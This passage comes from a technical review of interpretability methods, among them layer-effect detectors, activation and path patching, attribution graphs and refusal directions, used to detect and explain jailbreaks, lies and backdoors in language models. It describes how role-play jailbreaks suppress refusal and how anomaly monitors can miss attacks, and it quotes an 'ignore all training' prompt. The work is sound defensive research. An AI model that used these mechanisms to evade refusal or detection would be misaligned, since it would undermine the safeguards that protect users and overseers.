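An obvious improvement is to select layers by their effect on the output. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSCAN*, describe a detector from 2024, LLMScan, that intervenes on the model for every prompt it checks. First, it replaces each token of the prompt in turn with a dash and measures how far the scores in a few attention heads move. Then it skips each layer in turn and measures the change in the logit for the first token of the answer:

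$$CE_{x,\ell} = \mathrm{logit}_0 - \mathrm{logit}_0^{-\ell}$$

where $CE_{x,\ell}$ is the causal effect of layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and the last term is the logit when the model skips that layer. LLMScan summarises the token effects in five statistics, such as their average and spread, and keeps one number for each layer. Two small classifiers, one for tokens and one for layers, learn to separate normal from abnormal cases, and LLMScan averages their log probabilities.

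In the toy model, this method would give C an effect of zero, so it can rule out a pure bystander. But it takes much more computation than reading activations once. Checking a 100-token prompt on a 32-layer model requires about 132 extra runs, although some can stop early.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLMScan on lies, jailbreaks, toxic replies and backdoors, using four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The average AUC across 56 combinations of model and dataset was above 0.98. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The classifier using layer effects did better than the one using token effects in 39 of the 52 comparisons they count.

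Zhang and colleagues could not determine from the layer effects what the layers were doing. They asked Llama-2-7B for the capital of the Roman Republic, with and without an instruction to lie. When the model answered "Rome", a few layers had much larger effects than the rest. When it answered "Paris", many layers had similarly high effects. They first suggest that the additional layers may be adding details to make the lie credible. Later they suggest that the even pattern reflects a more passive mode, in which the model avoids its knowledge of the truth. These explanations are nearly opposite, and the measurements don't show which is right. In Llama-3.1, a few layers stood out even when the model was lying.

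Skipping a whole layer removes everything it does. If the first token's logit changes, the layer may have been helping the model lie, or it may have been doing something every answer needs, such as selecting which language to use.

LLMScan's prompts are also unmatched. The lying prompts contain instructions such as "Answer the following question with a lie" and the truthful ones don't, so the classifier might be recognising the instruction. The jailbreak tests are better designed than AbnorDetector's in one way, because they compare attacks with harmful requests in plain wording, which Zhang and colleagues treat as refused. But they include no harmless requests in attack templates, so a detector that recognised only the templates would do very well.

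### Does one layer control the outcome?

*Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, June 2026) applies a stricter test, checking whether restoring a single layer brings back the right answer. Tai took school-level maths problems that a model could solve and added misleading material until it got them wrong. The material was worked examples with wrong answers, a distracting puzzle, or a confident but false claim about the answer. The models were Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama3-8B (32 layers). This setup is a harmless stand-in for jailbreaking, and Tai is careful not to present it as a safety test.

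For each hijacked problem, Tai replaced the activations at one layer with those from the clean version of the problem while the model produced the first token of its reply. If the final answer returned to the correct one, the problem counted as repaired. Tai repeated this at about every second layer, on 19 to 30 problems for each combination of model and material:

| Model | Misleading material | Best layer | Repaired at that layer | Gap between best and worst layers |
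|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong examples | 16 | 42% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | puzzle | 26 | 60% | 57 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | false claim | 10 | 20% | 13 points |
| Llama3-8B | wrong examples | 16 | 63% | 57 points |
| Llama3-8B | puzzle | 14 | 40% | 40 points |
| Llama3-8B | false claim | 0 | 10% | 7 points |

A large gap means the choice of layer matters. To test whether the gaps were due to chance, Tai shuffled the layer labels within each problem 5,000 times and compared the results. Three of the six combinations passed after a correction for multiple tests: both puzzle cases, and the wrong examples on Llama3-8B. Their best layers were 26, 14 and 16, and Tai concludes that there is no universal layer. The false claims had no clear location when Tai changed the activations for only one token.

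Even within a combination, the evidence supports a range of layers much better than it supports any single layer. Tai repeatedly split the problems in half, used one half to choose a range of good layers, and tested that range on the other half. In the three successful combinations, layers inside the range repaired 18 to 45 percentage points more problems than layers outside it. But the single best layer was the same in both halves in at most 50% of the splits, and never for the wrong examples on Llama3-8B.

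In the most revealing experiment, Tai replaced the clean activations with random noise of a similar size. If the layer had lost the information needed for the right answer, noise should not restore it. For the wrong examples on Llama3-8B, clean activations repaired 63% of problems and noise only 23%, so the content of the activations clearly mattered. For the puzzles on the same model, clean activations repaired 38% of 60 problems and noise repaired 47%, a difference well within the margin of error. Interrupting the processing that the puzzle triggered may therefore be enough to restore the right answer.

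So a successful repair has at least two possible explanations, and an engineer can't tell which is correct just from knowing the layer. The difference matters for a defence because an interruption can also do damage. In a smaller test with the Llama puzzles, noise spoiled 35% of the answers that the model had got right on clean prompts, while activations taken from a different clean problem spoiled none.

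These figures call for caution because the samples are small and most of the experiments used compressed versions of the models. For the Qwen puzzles, patching layer 26 repaired 47 of 100 problems in one run but only 1 of 20 in another, and Tai gives no reason for the gap. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks behave the same way. Still, the study tests an assumption that AbnorDetector leaves untested, and whether that assumption holds depends on both the model and the attack. Whether an engineer could use such a layer to make a lasting change to the model is a separate question.

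### When a symptom is enough

None of this is a problem for someone who only wants to detect anomalies. In the toy model, C has no effect on the output, but it is the best component to monitor because it changes the most and always indicates whether A is active.

A company can also fix most of the problems with unmatched prompts without knowing what caused an anomaly. It can add refused requests and harmless templates to its tests, and set the threshold on its own users' prompts. Setting the threshold this way gave Tehabsim and colleagues better control of false alarms. They also found that detectors with high overall scores could still miss most of the attacks in a particular family. Anthropic's trial on live traffic suggests that a well-tested alarm needn't disturb many people.

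A symptom is useful only while it accompanies the misbehaviour. In the toy model, the alarm misses an attack if the prompt drives B directly, because A and C stay at 0. A harmless prompt that raises C but not B would cause a false alarm. Testing only with attacks that go through A would not reveal the first weakness. A defender could discover it after an attack succeeds, or beforehand by finding out what inputs B takes.

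## The case for tracing causes through circuits

The third position, that a defender must trace an anomaly to its cause, depends on intervening on parts smaller than a layer. A layer that affects the unwanted output contains many heads or thousands of neurons, most of which also have other functions, and suppressing the whole layer interferes with all of them. Someone who knows that two heads stop the model from refusing has much less to change, and can also look for other inputs that would activate the same two heads.

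García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using this approach before an attack. They find the circuit for a task, then use gradients to generate inputs that make the model fail at it. They then measure how much each part of the circuit adds to or subtracts from the logit of the right answer. A part with a large negative contribution is probably a weak point.

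A defender who starts from an alarm can follow a similar route from the flagged layer to the mechanism:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ only in the property under investigation.
2. Choose a number that measures the output.
3. Patch whole layers to see roughly where the difference matters.
4. Patch the individual heads and MLP sublayers in that region.
5. Break the important sublayers into features.
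6. Test the connections between these parts.
7. Check the resulting circuit on prompts that played no part in finding it.

Sharkey and colleagues say that if the last step fails, researchers must either divide the network differently or revise their account of what its parts do.

### Choosing the pair of prompts

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, so it can reveal only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from an Italian version locates the parts that store the sentence's language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark and recall its city. Neither pair reveals the parts that recognise a statement about a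 location, because both prompts in each pair need them.

The choice matters just as much for a jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but complies when the same request appears in a role-playing story. A defender could compare several pairs:

| Pair of prompts | What stays the same | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe and plain poison request | plain wording | the topic, including how the model recognises harm |
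| Cake recipe and poison request in the story | very little | topic and attack mixed together |
| Poison request, plain and in the story | the request | the attack, along with its length and style |
| Poison request in a story that works and in a similar one that fails | the request and most of the style | whatever makes the attack work |

The third pair is the natural place to start finding out why the jailbreak succeeds, and the fourth removes most of the remaining confounds. Patching one token position at a time requires prompts whose tokens line up, but a story adds many tokens. The researcher can pad the plain request with neutral text, or patch only the last position, where the model begins its reply.

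*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods, fixes the second prompt for every test example because that prompt largely defines the task. One of its tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second prompt contains a randomly chosen name, patching shows how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which isn't quite the same as how it produces the right name.

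### Measuring the output

The usual measure is a logit difference, which is the logit of one possible next token minus that of another. If a model's refusals begin with "I can't", a researcher might measure refusal by subtracting the logit of "Sure" from that of "I". A positive difference then favours refusing over complying.

Suppose the difference is +4 on the plain poison request and −2 on the version in the story. The researcher runs the plain request and saves the output of one attention head. They then run the story version and overwrite that head's output with the saved one. If the difference rises from −2 to +1, the head has restored half of the lost behaviour:

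$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{jailbroken}}}{m_{\text{refused}} - m_{\text{jailbroken}}} = \frac{1 + 2}{4 + 2} = 0.5$$

Barez and colleagues call this score counterfactual effect recovery. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. It becomes erratic when the two prompts give nearly the same output, because the denominator is then close to zero.

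The figure of 0.5 depends on the choice of measure. If "I" and "Sure" were the only possible tokens, differences of −2, +1 and +4 would correspond to refusal probabilities of 12%, 73% and 98%, so the same head would restore 71% of the gap in probability. If the measure is which token the model prefers, the head restores the whole effect, because the difference changes from negative to positive.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so, roughly, adds a fixed amount to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A yes-or-no measure is even worse for exploration. Suppose two other heads each raise the difference from −2 to −0.5 when patched alone. Neither patch changes the model's preference, so both heads would seem irrelevant on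 this measure, although patching them together would raise the difference to +1 if their effects add up.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can raise it by lowering the logit for "Sure" without restoring refusal. This is a particular risk when the model initially gives the wrong answer a high probability. Tai's random noise may have repaired some answers this way. Checking each logit separately helps, as does reading the full reply, since a model can start with "I can't" and go on to comply.

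These choices also affect published findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to six billion parameters and found that changing the measure or the method of corrupting the prompt could change which parts of the model seemed important.

### Patching in both directions

The worked example copied an activation from the refused run into the jailbroken one. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether a part of the model is sufficient to restore refusal. Noising copies an activation from the jailbroken run into the refused one, and tests whether refusal depends on that part.

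The results of the two tests can differ sharply. Imagine that one head, A, signals that a request is dangerous, and another, B, signals that the user means it seriously. The story silences both signals. What patching A finds depends on how the model combines them:

| Patch | The model refuses only if both signals are present | The model refuses if either signal is present |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the jailbroken run | no effect | refusal returns |
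| Silence A in the refused run | refusal fails | no effect |

A researcher would miss both heads in the first kind of model by using only denoising, and both in the second by using only noising. An engineer would also misjudge the repair. In the first model, strengthening A alone would not stop the jailbreak.

Denoising a late component can also make it look like the origin of a behaviour when it only passes on what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the saved activation comes from a run in which everything earlier was also clean. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream at the last position after the final block always restores the clean output exactly, so the result doesn't help identify the cause. When a researcher patches the last position layer by layer, the depth at which the score rises is informative, because a component near that depth has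 brought in the missing information.

Ablation needs no second prompt, but it is a less precise test. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, so setting a head's output to zero can put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, recommends zero ablation only when no contrasting pair is available. It warns that patching can also produce unnatural combinations of activations, though less often.

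### From components to connections

Patching a head changes what every later component receives, so it can't show which of those components matter. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from that head. Suppose head A responds to the fictional setting and a later head, B, takes A's output as input. A may suppress refusal only through B, or directly, with B amplifying the effect. Ordinary patching of A gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them, which matters for defence because neutralising B would stop the first mechanism but only weaken the second.

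The number of connections grows quickly. GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Even if each head is treated as having one input, the model has more than 11,000 connections between the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the output.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is a program that searches a model's connections for a circuit. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time. If the output measure changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and examines what feeds into it. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit. Barez and colleagues note that the result depends on the threshold and the order of the tests, and that the search is slow because each test requires another run of the model.

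Attribution patching replaces these separate tests with an estimate. The gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly, so multiplying it by the actual difference between the two runs gives an approximate effect:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the output measure and $h_{ij}$ is what component $i$ passes to component $j$. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation barely depends on the number of connections.

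The estimate fails when the model's output curves or jumps as the input changes. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 until its input exceeds 3, and then outputs the excess. Its input is 1 on the jailbroken prompt and 5 on the refused one, so replacing the first value with the second changes the output from 0 to 2. But the gradient at an input of 1 is zero, because a slight increase has no effect, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

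Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. At inputs of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the difference of 4 gives the correct answer of 2. This method takes several times as much computation.

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks, using models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. They kept a proposed circuit intact, replaced everything outside it with activations from the second prompt, and measured the circuit's faithfulness:

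$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

The "empty" circuit is the model with every component replaced. In the poison example, the full model gives +4 and the empty circuit gives −2. If a circuit containing 5% of the connections gives +3, its faithfulness is 5/6, or about 0.83.

To avoid favouring any one circuit size, they measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. Lower values are better:

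| Method | Names task, GPT-2 Small | Names task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow to run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

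Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps partly because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Whole components scored poorly, which supports the argument for working with smaller units. However, the scoring exaggerates the difference because including one component counts as including all of its outgoing connections.

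Methods have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects worked particularly well. Another approach trains a mask that removes as many connections as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that this usually produces smaller circuits, but that the result can change with the random starting point and the training settings.

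Most of these methods average over many examples of a task, but an alarm may concern a single strange prompt. A 2026 extension of attribution patching with integrated gradients finds circuits for individual prompts. This suits a defender better, because averaging could hide a jailbreak that works through an unusual circuit.

### From components to features

We can know that an MLP sublayer matters and still not know what it computes, because most of its neurons are polysemantic. A transcoder is a substitute for the sublayer, trained to produce nearly the same output from the same input. It uses a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The readable substitute in the Dallas example was a transcoder.

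Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version behind that example, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

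In these formulas $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to reduce the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features at once.

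The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. An average of about 235 were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. A smaller transcoder, built for an 18-layer research model, had an error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues used it to replace all the MLPs in that model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had left out the easiest prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

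A substitute that changes half of the answers can't explain the original model by itself. For each prompt they study, the researchers add back the part of every MLP output that the substitute misses, and hold the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors fixed at their original values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

An attribution graph is a map of this corrected computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the errors that the researchers added back, which they call error nodes. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

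$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "refuse this" feature receives 3 from a "dangerous chemical" feature (an activity of 2 times a weight of 1.5), −1 from a "fiction" feature (4 times −0.25), and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 2.5, and the graph explains most of it. If the error node contributed 5 instead, most of the explanation would be missing, and the researcher couldn't trace it any further, because nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

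A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the result on the real model, as in the Dallas experiments. In the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse many layers later.

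Two of the method's limitations cause particular problems for security work. The first is that the graph can't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt and ignored another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears once and "Aunt" appears again at the end. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because of the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the model picked out that word. If a jailbreak worked by drawing attention away from the harmful words, the graph wouldn't show the decisive step.

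The second is that error nodes can hide the cause of an activation on unusual text. The researchers gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. A transcoder will probably do worst on text unlike its training data, which is also the text most likely to set off an anomaly detector. This is a serious objection to relying on attribution graphs to explain alarms, although patching still works on such prompts because it uses the model's own activations.

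Graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can miss the cause when a jailbreak succeeds because a refusal feature stays inactive. Matched pairs help here too, since the graph for the refused prompt shows which features would normally have been active.

### Testing an explanation

A circuit with labelled features can offer an appealing but wrong explanation. Causal abstraction tests the explanation by writing it as a small causal model with a few named variables. An interchange intervention then changes a variable in the small model and the matching features in the language model. If the explanation is right, both models should give the same answer.

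Mueller and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If the researcher takes the "carry" value from the second sum and puts it into the first, the small model that represents the hypothesis gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the features thought to represent the carry from the language model's run on the second sum into its run on the first. If the language model also answers 32, that supports the hypothesis. The score is the share of such tests on which the two models agree.

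The same test could separate two explanations of a jailbreak. Either the story stops the model from registering that the request is harmful, or the model registers the harm but the story stops that judgement from leading to a refusal. Liu and colleagues inferred the second from their probes, without intervening. A researcher could copy the features for "harmful request" from the plain prompt into the story version. The model should now refuse if the first explanation is right, and still comply if the second is. The two explanations call for different repairs, but layer-level detection would give the same alarm for both.

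The test requires finding the right features, and the methods for this have had mixed success. Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn a set of directions inside an activation vector, did best overall in the benchmark. On science questions, it found a representation of the chosen answer in Llama-3.1 8B that passed 99% of the tests at the best layer. For the carry variable, the best result was 65%. Either the model doesn't add by carrying, or the method failed to find where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give some reason to doubt the carrying hypothesis. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate routes. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98.

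Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, a popular way of dividing an activation vector into features without starting from a hypothesis. These features did no better than the raw entries of the vector, which shows that readable features aren't automatically the right units for an intervention. The benchmark did not include transcoders, so this result isn't direct evidence against them.

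The last step is to test the complete circuit on a wider range of prompts. During exploration, small differences between prompts work best because they isolate what each part does. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend varying everything that the explanation covers and replacing all the components outside the circuit at once. Under this treatment, a refusal circuit should still produce refusals for requests and attacks that the researchers haven't used before. Disrupting the circuit should stop the refusals. Barez and colleagues add a control, which is to repeat both tests on randomly chosen components of the same total size. If a circuit passes, other circuits might pass too.

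### Availability and cost in 2026

These methods no longer require access to a company's private models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs on popular open models and a website for exploring the graphs. The library, *circuit-tracer*, also lets researchers set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. It needs a transcoder already trained for the model being studied.

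Training a cross-layer transcoder takes more computing than any other step. Ameisen and colleagues say it can require considerable expense and effort, which are spread over the many prompts the transcoder is used on. Training a separate transcoder for each layer also works, but the resulting graphs are harder to read. On one prompt about capital cities, their average path from input to output had 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. Patching and attribution patching need no transcoder, so a team with a small budget can still identify important heads and connections, though not what each one represents.

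Human labour may be harder to reduce. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, and people still have to label and group the features. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes with addition features when they relied on text samples, and found these mistakes only because they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list for harmful requests, and the researchers expect distinguishing dozens of slightly different refusal features to be much harder.

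The evidence that the tools work also comes mainly from easier problems. All four benchmark tasks have a single correct answer researchers know in advance, and none involves a refusal or an attacker. Good scores on these tasks show that the methods can find parts of the model that matter, but the scores may be a poor guide to how well the methods work on a long, deliberately confusing prompt.

For now, a company could use these methods on a sample of the prompts its detector flags, or on known attacks before releasing a model. Either use is worth the effort only if one explanation applies to many attacks, because otherwise each new jailbreak would require a new investigation.

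## Causes found in jailbreaks

Researchers who have traced jailbreaks inside a model reach very different conclusions about their causes. Some can restore a refusal with about six small changes, while others remove the most suspicious-looking features and see no effect. Some find the decisive parts near the start of the network, and others find them near the end. Part of the disagreement is probably real, but much of it comes from differences in what each team compared and measured.

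### A single direction for refusal

The best-known result dates from 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged a chat model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing one direction in the residual stream from the activations largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the effect works both ways, this is much stronger evidence that the direction causes refusal than a probe can provide.

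It also suggests that jailbreaks may work by lowering a harmful request's projection onto this direction. Suppose a plain harmful request has a projection of 6 and a cake recipe has a projection of 1. If a role-playing story lowers the harmful request's projection to 2, the model would treat it much like the recipe.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) calls this a global explanation because it applies one account to every jailbreak. The paper cites several findings that complicate it. In one study, the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Another found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack can prevent refusal even when the model represents the request as harmful. Other studies suggest that models represent refusal along several directions, or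 that different attacks suppress it in different ways.

Even if every jailbreak did lower the projection, a defender would still need to know which earlier part of the model lowered it.

### A refusal that came too late

Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the prompt never contained the dangerous word, and the model had to put it together from pieces. In the attribution graph, separate features contributed the pieces directly to the output. The model didn't represent the whole word until it had written it, so until then there was nothing to activate its refusal features.

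The model could have refused once the word was in the text, but it began to answer and refused only after finishing a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the delay partly to features that kept the sentence going by promoting grammatical and consistent text.

This jailbreak had two causes, one after the other, and neither was an attack on the refusal mechanism. Strengthening the refusal direction might have shortened the answer, but it wouldn't have helped the model recognise the request sooner.

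### Comparing graphs in pairs

A single graph can't show whether other jailbreaks work the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a common pattern across 30 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmless prompt and an attack. The researchers drew a graph for each prompt and matched features between the two graphs in each pair. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, with transcoders for the first six of its 32 layers. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

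One of their measures, path rerouting, concerns chains of features. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and rerouting is the relative change in that strength:

$$R(p) = \frac{\left|A(p;\text{attack}) - A(p;\text{clean})\right|}{A(p;\text{clean})}$$

If the weights on a path are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its strength is 0.2. If the attack reduces the middle weight to 0.2, the strength falls to 0.05 and $R$ is 0.75. Wagle and colleagues averaged this over the 20 strongest paths of each harmless prompt. The other three measures count features:

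| Measure | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.010 |
| Graph deviation (share of features without a match) | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Attack emergence (features active only in the attack) | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Safety suppression (features that lost over half their activity) | −0.127 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass the model's safety features instead of switching them off. Their data can't support the claim that the features aren't switched off. The clean prompts are harmless, so refusal features should already be inactive on them, leaving no activity to suppress. The "safety suppression" measure also counts every feature that weakened, including any unrelated to safety, such as features for recipes or poems.

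The rerouting result is also fragile. With four measures, a standard correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, so the result's p-value of 0.010 only just passes. When the researchers extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new rerouting values were unrelated to the old ones for the same pairs. They attribute this to poor transcoders in some of the added layers. But two of the original six layers also had poor transcoders, which captured only 21% and 44% of the variation in what they were meant to reproduce.

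With so few successes, one wrong label would matter a lot. In the main example of a successful attack, the reply begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal. The researchers generated only ten tokens at this stage and say that longer replies go on to give technical content.

The prompts in each pair also differ in subject. One pair consists of a question about photosynthesis and an instruction to ignore all training, so a change in the paths could reflect the new subject, the new style or the attack. In 11 attacks that lead from a harmless subject to a harmful one, the four that succeeded had rerouting values between 0.88 and 1.49, and the seven that failed had values between 0.12 and 0.67. The harmful subject alone can't explain the gap, since one success and one failure ended on the same subject.

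However, the researchers singled out this group after seeing the results, and they added one of the four successes to it by hand. The cut-off also doesn't work outside the group. The mean and spread reported for all 30 pairs imply that at least one of the other attacks scored above 0.88 and still failed.

An appendix describes a further 500 pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded. These pairs matched prompts on unrelated subjects, and path rerouting was exactly zero for all of them. Wagle and colleagues explain that the two graphs shared almost no features, so there were no common paths to compare. By the formula above, a path that disappears should score 1, so the program presumably skipped such paths. This result doesn't show whether the earlier finding replicates, but it does mean that the measure works only when someone has already found a harmless prompt that closely resembles the attack.

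For each successful attack, Wagle and colleagues then set the three features that had emerged most strongly to zero. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks spread their effect over many features, so that others compensate for the loss of a few. Such redundancy is a known problem for ablation, but it may not explain this result, because in one of the four attacks only three features had emerged and the ablation presumably removed all of them. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose features by how active they were, not by how much they affected the output.

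The cause may instead have been outside the features. Wagle and colleagues measured how far the graph's predictions were from the model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.0014 with the error nodes included and about 47 without them, so the readable features alone predicted essentially unrelated text. The researchers present this as proof that error nodes are necessary, but it also shows how little of the computation their features explain.

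The abstract states that targeted interventions "improve model robustness" and that the experiments covered several models. But the paper describes only the four interventions that failed, and all the attacks were on one model.

### Restoring refusal on one prompt

Kumar and Ahuja had much more success with a method called LOCA. It starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets the same request answered. Because the request is the same, differences in topic matter far less than in Wagle and colleagues' pairs. LOCA then searches for the smallest set of changes to the jailbroken run that makes the model refuse again.

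"Local" means that the explanation covers one jailbreak of one request. It may not hold for other attacks, or even for the same attack with a different request. The term doesn't mean that the changes are close together in the model, although LOCA makes all of them at a single layer, which the researcher picks.

Each change affects one feature at one token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, and each is a direction $v$ of length 1. LOCA removes the jailbroken activation's component along $v$ and puts in the component from the refused run:

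$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{jail}} - v v^\top h_{\text{jail}} + v v^\top h_{\text{plain}}$$

If the jailbroken activation is (3, 1), the plain one is (0.5, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), the result is (0.5, 1), which differs from the jailbroken activation only in the chosen feature.

LOCA estimates the effect of each possible change from the gradient, as attribution patching does:

$$d(i, v) = \left(g_i^\top v\right)\left(h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{jail}}\right)^\top v$$

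Here $g_i$ is the gradient, at token $i$, of the divergence between the next-token probabilities in the refused and jailbroken runs. For example, if strengthening a "harmful request" feature by 1 would lower the divergence by 0.8, and the feature is 1.5 stronger in the plain request, the estimated effect is −0.8 × 1.5 = −1.2. LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, reruns the model, recalculates every estimate and repeats.

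LOCA lines up the two prompts by repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request until the lengths match. The chat template tokens after the request are the same in both prompts, so they need no adjustment.

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800, produced by 35 methods, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. They allowed up to 20 changes. Llama-3.1-8B needed six to eight on average in its early layers, and the refusal returned in every case from layer 7 onwards. The other models needed more changes and mostly deeper layers:

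| Model | Average number of changes | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 to 8 | early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | 36 onwards |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 10 |

Two earlier methods generally failed even after 20 changes. One of them, by Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), collects the features closest to the refusal direction and keeps those with the largest estimated effect on the output. Both methods average gradients over all the tokens and choose all the features at once, so they can miss a feature that matters at only one position or only after another change. LOCA also did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its two refinements, which are treating each token position separately and choosing features one at a time.

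The comparison somewhat favours LOCA, because its search directly minimises the difference in the first token of the reply and the main scores also depend on that token. These scores miss attacks in which the model opens with a refusal and then complies. For about 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja had another program judge full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still did best.

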